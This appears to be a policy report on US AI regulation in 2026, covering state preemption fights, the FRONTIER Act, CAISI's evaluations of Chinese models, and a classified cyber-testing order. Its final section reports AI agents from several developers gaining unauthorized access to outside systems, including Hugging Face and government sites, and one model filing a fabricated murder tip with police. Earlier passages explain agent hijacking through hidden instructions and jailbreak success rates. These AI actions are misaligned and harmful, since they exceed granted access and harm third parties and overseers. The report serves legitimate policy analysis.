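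The FTC's theory is weakest where it moves from "changed" to "deceives". A company that tells its users how it adjusts the model has not obviously misled them, and if it can obey the state law openly, the conflict disappears. EPIC objected more broadly, telling the commission on July 31 that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law". A policy statement only announces how an agency reads a statute, and judges can read the statute differently. The theory also doesn't reach the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, which don't make developers alter what their models tell users. Those laws punish false statements about risk, which is close to the FTC's own job.

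### What happened in Colorado and Utah

xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act. No court ruled on either suit before Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026. The new law relies mainly on notices to the public, and EPIC said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

The federal suit may have contributed to the replacement of Colorado's original act, but legislators had already postponed that act once, so they had doubts before the Justice Department got involved. The replacement also left the administration's legal theories untested. By the end of November 2026, neither the task force nor the FTC had obtained a ruling that a state AI law was invalid.

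In Utah, the administration opposed a pending bill that came closer to the subject of catastrophic risk. HB 286, by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, used the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 53 and put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. Those developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents to the state within 15 days, and whistleblowers could have sued. After the bill passed a House committee without dissent, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader on February 12, calling the bill "unfixable" and saying it was "categorically opposed" to it. The bill died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5 percent of the vote.

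Broadband Breakfast's accounts of the federal moves describe no suit against the three laws already on the books, SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The executive order and the FTC's theory targeted laws like Colorado's. The campaign did not deter the states. Hochul signed the final RAISE amendment a week after the White House framework, and Pritzker signed SB 315 five days after the FTC vote. The administration could still sue, and the RAISE Act will be an easier target once it takes effect on January 1, 2027. So far, the only federal proposal to target these three laws by name has come from Congress.

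### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. In a joint op-ed that DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes, they argued that AI policy would last only if "written by both parties". Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, while Trahan wanted stronger oversight of AI companies.

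The draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. A document from Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft itself did not distinguish between federalizing and preempting. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the state laws would survive, which is hard to reconcile with the document from Trahan's office.

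The draft quickly drew opposition. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said it turned the states' floor into "a federal ceiling". In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that companies would use the three-year clause in court to challenge other kinds of state measures. Massachusetts groups, including Common Cause, pressed Trahan to reconsider, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). LawAI opposed the draft as written but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

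The sponsors revised it for seven weeks and introduced it as the *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925, on July 23. The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sorts companies into tiers, and companies in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each model; report critical safety incidents |
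| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; register; send summaries of risk from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over 36 months | Undergo continuing assessment by a licensed verification organization |

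Because the bill counts spending, it covers companies that the states' $500 million revenue test misses. A start-up that has spent $3 billion and sold $60 million of its product over three years would count as large under the bill but not under SB 53. The bill lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could extend the bill to smaller training runs if they began to produce dangerous models.

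The annual audit resembles the one in Illinois, where an auditor checks whether the company kept its own promises. The verification organizations would go further and judge whether the promises are good enough. They would have access to unredacted records and staff, and would report at least every six months to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. An organization could lose its license if a model it had verified failed the standard, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored an adequate fix. That risk gives it a reason to be strict that an ordinary auditor paid by the company lacks.

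The standard is loose. A model passes if its benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. For example, a model might save 10,000 lives through better medicine but have a 1 percent chance of helping cause an attack that kills 100,000. The expected deaths are 1,000, a tenth of the lives saved, so the model could pass. Many people would want a stricter rule for risks of that size, and the estimates would be guesses.

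Incident reporting would be broader than in the states. Theft of model weights and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a death or injury. OpenAI's loss of control over the agents that broke into Hugging Face would probably have been reportable under this definition. A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it has good reason to believe one has occurred, and 24 hours to tell the police if death or serious injury is imminent.

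Unlike any state law, the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could impose a provisional suspension of up to 45 days, then a 90-day order that could be renewed on a new finding. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and willful violations could lead to prison. No other federal official, including the president, could use any other authority to restrict a model on that ground.

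The June draft protected whistleblowers across the industry, but the July bill has no provisions on them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized the omission. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* noted the odd result that an employee could report an incident through the bill's own confidential channel and then lose their job for it.

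### What section 9(b) would override

Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers related to outside auditing, incident reporting, or transparency about catastrophic risk. States would keep their generally applicable laws, rules for companies and people who use AI, protections for minors, and control over their own purchases.

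This is much narrower in subject than the June draft but longer in time, because the bar now has no end date instead of a three-year limit. Some people in the later debate missed the change. On December 1, Fiefia was still criticizing a three-year freeze.

The word "new" could refer only to obligations that states create after the bill becomes law, which would spare SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. But the clause bans states from enforcing such obligations as well as adopting them, which suggests that it also covers existing laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists all three laws as targets, but the summary isn't part of the statute, and a state could argue for the narrower reading in court. California's and Illinois's whistleblower rules are more likely to survive, since protecting employees from retaliation isn't clearly one of the three areas the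 clause covers.

Section 9 has no delayed start, so the bar would apply as soon as the president signed the bill. The Under Secretary would then have 180 days to open the channel for incident reports, and large developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks. If the bar covers existing state laws, a developer could go nearly six months with no enforceable duty to report an incident to the state or federal government. Congress could prevent this gap by adding a sentence that keeps state duties in force until the federal ones begin.

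### A floor instead of a ceiling

On November 19, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would override state laws that protect the public less than the federal law does and keep stronger ones in force. She had not released the full text by November 29.

Obernolte has not agreed to a federal floor. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may move ahead without him. According to the Politico report, her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop its own successors with few people involved. Obernolte's reluctance isn't surprising, because he accepted audits and emergency orders in exchange for a uniform national rule, and a floor would remove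 most of that uniformity.

New York's 72-hour reporting deadline illustrates the difference. In the earlier example, a developer's staff learn at 9 a.m. on a Monday that a model has deceived the company's monitoring. Suppose the federal bill is law and its reporting channel is open. Both the RAISE Act and the bill treat the deception as a critical safety incident.

| State rule | Under the July ceiling, if it covers existing laws | Under the November floor |
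|---|---|---|
| New York's present clock, 72 hours | Report to the Commerce Department by 9 a.m. Thursday; New York can't demand its own report | Report to Commerce by 9 a.m. Thursday; New York's duty may or may not survive |
| New York shortens its clock to 48 hours | The change is void; report to Commerce by 9 a.m. Thursday | Report to New York by 9 a.m. Wednesday and to Commerce by 9 a.m. Thursday |
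| California's present clock, 15 days | California can't enforce it; report to Commerce by 9 a.m. Thursday | The federal clock replaces it |

Under a federal ceiling, the reporting deadline would remain, but New York could no longer change it. The state's attorney general could sign up to receive the federal reports and could sue under the federal law, though a suit by the US attorney general over the same violations would put the state's suit on hold. The office New York created to review such reports would have no right to receive them, and its power to require more detail by rule would have no effect on them.

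If federal law sets a floor that preserves "more protective" state laws, provisions that are only equally strict may not survive, such as New York's 72-hour deadline, which matches the federal one. A court might also compare the laws as a whole. New York's law is weaker on stolen weights, while its fines reach $3 million for a repeat offense, compared with $1 million per day under the federal law. Trahan has not yet published her text, so it is unclear who would decide whether to compare the laws clause by clause or as a whole.

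### One national rule or fifty

The chief economist of CCIA, a trade group, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including some $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers all state AI laws, of which the group counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone, and only a tiny fraction of those can concern frontier developers. Schruers argued on December 1 that conflicting rules hit small businesses hardest (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That is a fair point about rules for chatbots or hiring software, but it doesn't apply to frontier developers, because a company that can pay for 10^26 operations is not a small business.

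The argument for a national rule is better for frontier models. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon endangers every state, and only the federal government has the classified knowledge to test for that properly. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. The frontier laws are therefore probably the ones states could most reasonably give up, provided they got a working federal law in return.

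The case for state authority depends on that condition. States acted because Congress didn't, and Fiefia values them as places to try out rules that Congress can copy, as the FRONTIER Act copied much of SB 53 and SB 315. A federal system would also depend heavily on the people running it. Under the July bill, the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary, so a department hostile to regulation could license lenient verifiers, raise the thresholds and never issue an emergency order. States could respond with stricter laws if the federal law were a floor, but if it were a ceiling, they could do little beyond suing companies under it.

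Butler proposes that Congress find the strongest state protections and match them in federal law, leaving courts to settle any direct conflicts. This might satisfy both sides in practice, because a state has little reason to legislate where federal law is already as strict as it wants. But industry would have no guarantee that a state wouldn't pass a stricter law the next year.

### What the midterms may change

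Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for Republicans, and 56 of 100 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed H.R. 9925 as still in committee in September. If both chambers do not pass the bill before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will expire, and Trahan or Obernolte will have to introduce it again.

A federal ceiling with little regulation behind it, like the 2025 moratorium, now has almost no chance of passing Congress. A bill setting a federal floor could pass the House on Democratic votes alone, but in the Senate it would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. If Trump vetoed it, an override would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats are 31 votes short of that in the House and 11 short in the Senate. Trump's December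 2025 order called for a framework that forbids conflicting state laws, so he seems unlikely to sign a floor without getting something in return.

Democrats are also divided over how far to go. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists several rival proposals. Representative Ted Lieu wants developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new safety agency exists. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, will be in the House. On December 1, Butler and Fiefia doubted that a comprehensive AI law would pass within a year, and Schruers expected some movement but questioned how much a bill would cover.

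The elections may matter sooner in the states. Democrats flipped six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. They also won the attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, which could sue under a federal AI law if it allowed state enforcement. If several of these states copy New York's or Illinois's AI law in 2027, companies will have more reason to accept a strict federal law in exchange for uniform rules. Fiefia, now a state senator-elect, plans to reintroduce his Utah bill in the coming session.

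## Voluntary and classified federal testing, June 2025 to August 2026

While Congress argued over preemption, no federal law required anyone to test a frontier model. CAISI's testing still depended on developers' consent, and the classified testing scheme that Trump ordered in June 2026 is also voluntary.

### CAISI's agreements and its reports on Chinese models

CAISI inherited the AI Safety Institute's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2026, it announced that it would also work with Microsoft, Google and xAI, but the announcement soon disappeared. White House officials had told CAISI to remove it while they finished an executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times. Removing the announcement did not itself cancel the agreements, and Transformer's *Making CAISI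 the AI agency we need* reported that summer that CAISI was still testing frontier models. Little of this work on American models became public. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

CAISI published much more about Chinese models, as the AI Action Plan had directed. It could test most of them without permission because their developers publish the weights, so CAISI could run the models on its own servers.

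| Published | Chinese model | American comparison models | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
| December 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Best Chinese model at its release, but behind the American leaders |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind |
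| July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Similar overall to an American model released six months earlier |
| July 2026 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | The strongest American models at cyberattacks | Far behind them, but ahead of GLM-5.2 |

The September 2025 report used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI built with universities and other agencies. It covered security and political content as well as ability. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent work for the attacker instead of the user. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those built on American frontier models to follow such instructions. With a common jailbreak, the same model complied with 94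 percent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

CAISI also found that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5 mini.

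In its December report, CAISI described Kimi K2 Thinking as only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. Kimi's scores were slightly better than that description suggests. Both models solved 40 percent of one set of cyber tasks, compared with 73.5 percent for GPT-5, but on the other set Kimi scored 50.5 percent and DeepSeek 36.7 percent. Kimi also narrowly beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests. Kimi's answers matched about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese and 7 percent when it asked in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

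### How CAISI measures a gap in months

CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind comes from a statistical method originally developed for school examinations. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The method gives model *i* an ability θᵢ and task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, chosen so that the formula below fits the observed results as well as possible:

probability that model *i* solves task *j* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

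CAISI reports ability on a scale where a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. In its May report, CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 a score of 800, Opus 4.6 a score of 999 and GPT-5.5 a score of 1260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 percent of the time, and Opus 4.6 about 76 percent. CAISI expresses the gap in months by comparing a Chinese model with earlier American models. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

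DeepSeek V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests but fell well behind on abstract reasoning (46 percent against 63), on rewriting software in another programming language (44 against 60) and on a set of hard hacking exercises (32 against 46). CAISI's overall score gives each of its five subjects equal weight. More weight on mathematics would have shortened the lag, and more on hacking would probably have lengthened it.

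CAISI also overstated DeepSeek's claims about V4. It wrote that DeepSeek's data showed V4 to be about as capable as American models released two months earlier. But DeepSeek's technical paper puts V4 three to six months behind the frontier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

Independent estimates are roughly in line with CAISI's. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In a separate Epoch AI comparison, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have been only four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Eight months is therefore a reasonable estimate, but probably toward the high end for 2026.

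### Objections to the evaluations

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the AI developer Eric Hartford (2025) called the September report "a political hit piece disguised as science" and objected that there was no evidence of backdoors, spyware or data theft. Lutnick had invited this criticism by announcing the report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But the main findings concerned other matters, including how easily a model can be hijacked, which a business needs to know before letting it read email, even if the model has no backdoor.

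CAISI's later reports partly answer the complaint. For the V4 evaluation, CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the unflattering ones afterward, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check its setup. It also published results that favored the Chinese companies. V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, reversing the previous year's finding on cost. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on the model, and CAISI judged it probably more robust than other open-weight models.

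The comparison of safeguards is still somewhat uneven. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from its downloaded weights but tested the American models with the filters their developers add to the public service. It acknowledged that Z.ai's service might have given different results. The test is fair for someone who downloads the model, as a malicious user probably would, since anyone with the weights can also remove the refusals. It is less informative for a business choosing between two online services.

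### Why the White House returned to testing before release

In spring 2026, the administration became worried about an American model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. CAISI later tested this ability with benchmarks including ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets toward a working attack using each of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser.

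| Model | ExploitBench | Hard hacking exercises solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |

CAISI ran the American models in these tests with their outer safeguards switched off to measure their maximum capabilities. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on the exercises, so Anthropic was soon no longer the only company with such a capable model.

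Attackers can use a model of this kind to find flaws to exploit, and defenders can use it to find and repair the same flaws, so whoever gets it first can benefit. This gives the government a reason to want early access that has little to do with regulation, which probably made testing easier to accept for an administration that had spent a year attacking regulation.

Trump's advisers still disagreed about model evaluation. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted it to give more weight to security, while David Sacks, a venture capitalist and White House adviser on AI, warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow deployment. The White House had an order ready on May 21 and withdrew it the same day. On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which Stanciuc (2026) calls "slimmed-down" in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after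 three months*.

### What section 3 of the order provides

The testing scheme is in section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set it up. They had to consult NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI.

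The agencies had to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The wording is slightly unclear. Read literally, it refers to the threshold, but most commentators, including the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, take it to cover individual models as well. That reading is more practical because somebody has to apply the threshold.

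The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework lets a developer ask whether a model in development is a covered model. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The partners are meant to be organizations that need early access to defend themselves, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

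Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of banks and power companies on November 1 and to the public a week later. The government could have it from October 2, but the order sets no minimum, so a developer that handed the model over on October 30 would also be taking part. Because the 30 days count back from the release to partners, it is unclear what happens when a company releases a model directly to the public. A model that the company keeps for its own use has no release date. Joe O'Brien of IAPS raised this problem on the day of the signing, and *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* (Rosen and O'Brien) reports that he wants the NSA to include internal models explicitly.

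The order doesn't specify what the government should do about a bad result. The October 2024 memorandum at least required the testers to recommend a response. Theo Bearman of IAPS asked for the framework to set out how companies should act on findings before releasing a model more widely.

Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models, so the framework cannot be turned into a licensing requirement by interpretation. The clause limits only section 3, and the government has other powers. According to Transformer, later in June the Commerce Department used export controls to block foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Developers deciding whether to volunteer would have noticed both actions.

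### Comparison with the order of 2023

Some of the new order's tasks resemble those in Biden's Executive Order 14110, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the legal duties are very different.

| Subject | Executive Order 14110, section 4.2 | Executive Order 14409, section 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Training plans | Developers had to report them | No duty |
| Ownership and security of model weights | Developers had to report them | No duty |
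| Red-team results | Developers had to report them | No duty; the government tests models that developers offer |
| Large computing clusters | Owners had to report location and power | No duty |
| Foreign customers of American cloud companies | Commerce had to propose reporting rules | No provision |
| Which models count | Published compute threshold, with a definition based on ability | Classified threshold based on cyber ability |
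| Risks | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
| Government access before release | None; separate voluntary agreements provided it | Up to 30 days, if the developer agrees |
| Early access for defenders | No provision | Trusted partners |
| Power to stop a release | None | None, and an explicit bar on licensing |
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | No specific statute |

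The 2026 order is better designed in one respect. It sorts models by what they can do, as critics of compute thresholds had asked, and provides for the government to test them itself instead of reading the developer's account. The nearest precedent is the classified cyber testing in Biden's 2024 memorandum, which Trump put under review on his first day back in office, sixteen months before he ordered something quite similar.

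The new scheme is voluntary, so it does not replace the old duty to report large training runs. According to the Congressional Research Service, this leaves gaps because developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find anything.

The subject matter is also narrower, so a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. Bearman argued that the government should count chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities, and the ability to speed up AI research, so that it learns of those dangers before they appear. CAISI could still test for such risks under its own agreements, though with a small fraction of the NSA's resources.

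### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ended on August 1. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that a White House official said the agencies had completed the framework by then and that talks on the next steps were under way. The administration did not make the text public, CBS News reported in September.

The public therefore knows the order's outline but very little about how the scheme works. The threshold is classified, and the government has not disclosed which companies take part, how many models it has examined or who the trusted partners are. OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely participants, since both had given CAISI access for nearly two years, but that is a guess. CAISI's role is also unclear. The order doesn't mention CAISI, though Transformer wrote in the summer that it would reportedly have a "crucial" role in the new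 voluntary standards.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) expected the scheme to become less voluntary over time. If most large developers join, the others may face informal pressure, and customers or courts could come to treat participation as the standard of care. That seems likely for American companies, particularly after the export controls in June. Foreign developers have more reason to stay out because, as the firm points out, sending an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency could cause them trouble at home.

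Companies that take part also accept some risk. The safety of their secrets depends on the confidentiality and intellectual property terms, and the government will hold sensitive details of several companies' best models in one place, which makes it an attractive target for spies. The choice of trusted partners has commercial effects too. For example, a bank with early access to a strong hacking model can repair its systems before its competitors can.

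### Money, directors and the end of public reports

CAISI was poorly equipped to compete for a role. Congress gives it $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. It calculates that the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Both accounts imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million, so they differ mainly in whether they count the loan.

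A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Supporters wanted more, but a House rule on spending ceilings prevented it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected the extra money to let CAISI do what it already does "maybe a little bit better". The legal basis may matter more than the money, because an office that exists only by the Commerce Secretary's decision is easy to bypass.

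CAISI also kept losing directors. In April 2026, the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. Hindustan Times reported that some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and in November the head of NIST was still filling in. CAISI had kept some very good specialists, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI. During the dispute over Mythos and Fable, Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the technology could do, but Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on a decision made mostly by people close to the president.

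CAISI stopped publishing its assessments in stages, and accounts don't entirely agree. In the week after Trump signed the order, officials including Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing while agencies carried out the order. Some in the administration, who had thought the order gave CAISI's existing work to a new group, saw this as a move by Cairncross and his allies to take control of model evaluation.

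CAISI nevertheless published two more assessments. The GLM-5.2 assessment is dated July 8 but gives the developer's market value as of July 17, so it can't have come out before then. The Kimi K3 assessment, a joint study with the British institute, came out on July 23 and was updated on August 12. Both are about Chinese models, so the White House may have made an exception for them or approved them individually. Both also include results for American models, so the rule can't have been a simple ban on publishing those.

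By November, ABC News was reporting that the center had stopped publishing its research. ABC dates the first questions from Congress to August, but Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, had already raised the matter in a June letter. He supported the administration's work on critical infrastructure and valued CAISI's work on DeepSeek because it helped businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms". The stated reason for the halt, that agencies were still implementing the order, should have mostly stopped applying once they had finished the framework. A lasting transfer of influence from a civilian office to the security agencies better explains why the center stopped publishing.

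### Secrecy and outside checks

There are good reasons to classify some of this work. If the NSA published its benchmark, developers could train their models to score just below the threshold, and foreign intelligence services would learn which attacks the agency considers hard. The NSA also knows more about hacking than NIST does. It can examine a model under classified conditions without first deciding what is safe to publish, which saves time when the window is at most 30 days.

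Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether their models qualify, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria, although it normally can for a federal standard. If the NSA sets the threshold too high, outsiders will not find out until a model below it causes damage. CAISI, by contrast, publishes results, so outside readers can see that GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench in one report and 24 percent in the next, or that DeepSeek went from a cost disadvantage in 2025 to a cost advantage by 2026, and adjust their confidence accordingly.

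Because CAISI publishes nothing, it is also hard to judge the quality of its testing. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have missed them, or it may have reported others privately, and outsiders cannot tell which.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects mainly that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. Its author, Mingyan Liu, proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These nonprofit centers already do classified work and take no money from AI developers. Liu also proposes that NIST publish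 criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does, so that a utility, for example, could see whether it qualified. Cleared officials would still make the final decision, as they do when the government approves cloud services.

Publishing the criteria for which hospitals and power companies qualify would have very little downside, since they don't need to be secret and the choice is otherwise open to favoritism. The assessors are a more limited improvement. They are independent of the developers, but their funding comes from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could catch a badly designed test, but would be less likely to tell the public that the NSA had ignored their advice. Bearman's suggestion, access standards that let qualified third parties run their own evaluations, would do more for outside scrutiny but would give more people access to unreleased models.

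The other difficulty is finishing within the 30 days. Bearman notes that evaluators working with AI companies have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time they had. Liu argues that the added cost is manageable because the centers already have contracts, secure buildings and staff, but these don't give the assessors more time. The assessors would do better to check the benchmark before any model arrives and leave the NSA to run it.

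The government can also publish results without publishing the test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. It adds that the network had no active defenders, so the result is only weak evidence of how the model would perform against a well-guarded company. This kind of summary shows readers roughly how dangerous the model is and how much to trust the estimate, while giving attackers almost nothing useful. The NSA could release a similar summary for a covered frontier model once the model was on sale.

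## The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force, July to December 2026

The classified tests that Trump ordered in June apply to models that developers are about to release. The incidents that shaped AI politics for the rest of 2026 happened earlier, while companies were training and evaluating their models. AI agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reached or tried to reach outside systems without permission, and some of those systems' operators learned of it months later.

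### What the companies disclosed, and when

| Developer | Outside system | When | Who found out, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Three companies | May | Google took about four months to confirm it |
| OpenAI | Australian Medicare statistics portal | June | Australia's government heard on September 10 |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | July | OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face and announced it on July 21 |
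| Anthropic | Philadelphia police website for tips | July 18 | Anthropic noticed on September 28; police heard on October 7 |
| OpenAI | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Census Bureau websites | Summer | The agencies heard in the weeks before September 25 |

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the intrusion into Medicare, the country's public health insurance program, according to The Insider's Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent had opened patient records. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports an 84-day delay in telling Australia.

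During an automated test on randomly selected websites, an Anthropic model submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. The police system flagged it as spam, so it never reached investigators. Anthropic told the police and the White House about the tip, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police called the "two-month delay" unacceptable, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports, though the delay was 81 days. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations.

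On September 25, OpenAI disclosed its agents' activity on American government websites. It said the agents had reached only public information, and the SEC and the Commerce Department, which includes the Census Bureau, knew of no access to nonpublic information. The same day, the research lab Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack the Education Department's civil rights office. It also found suspicious activity on federal and state websites, but could not clearly trace all of it to OpenAI (Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies*, 2026). Altman admitted that OpenAI had not disclosed some incidents as quickly as it would have liked (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*).

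The four companies disclosed roughly 30 such incidents between July and October. An executive at the security company Mitiga, writing in TechRadar, estimates that the true number is above 80 and that about half reached an outside party. He has a commercial interest in the subject, but Transluce's findings also suggest that the companies' lists were incomplete.

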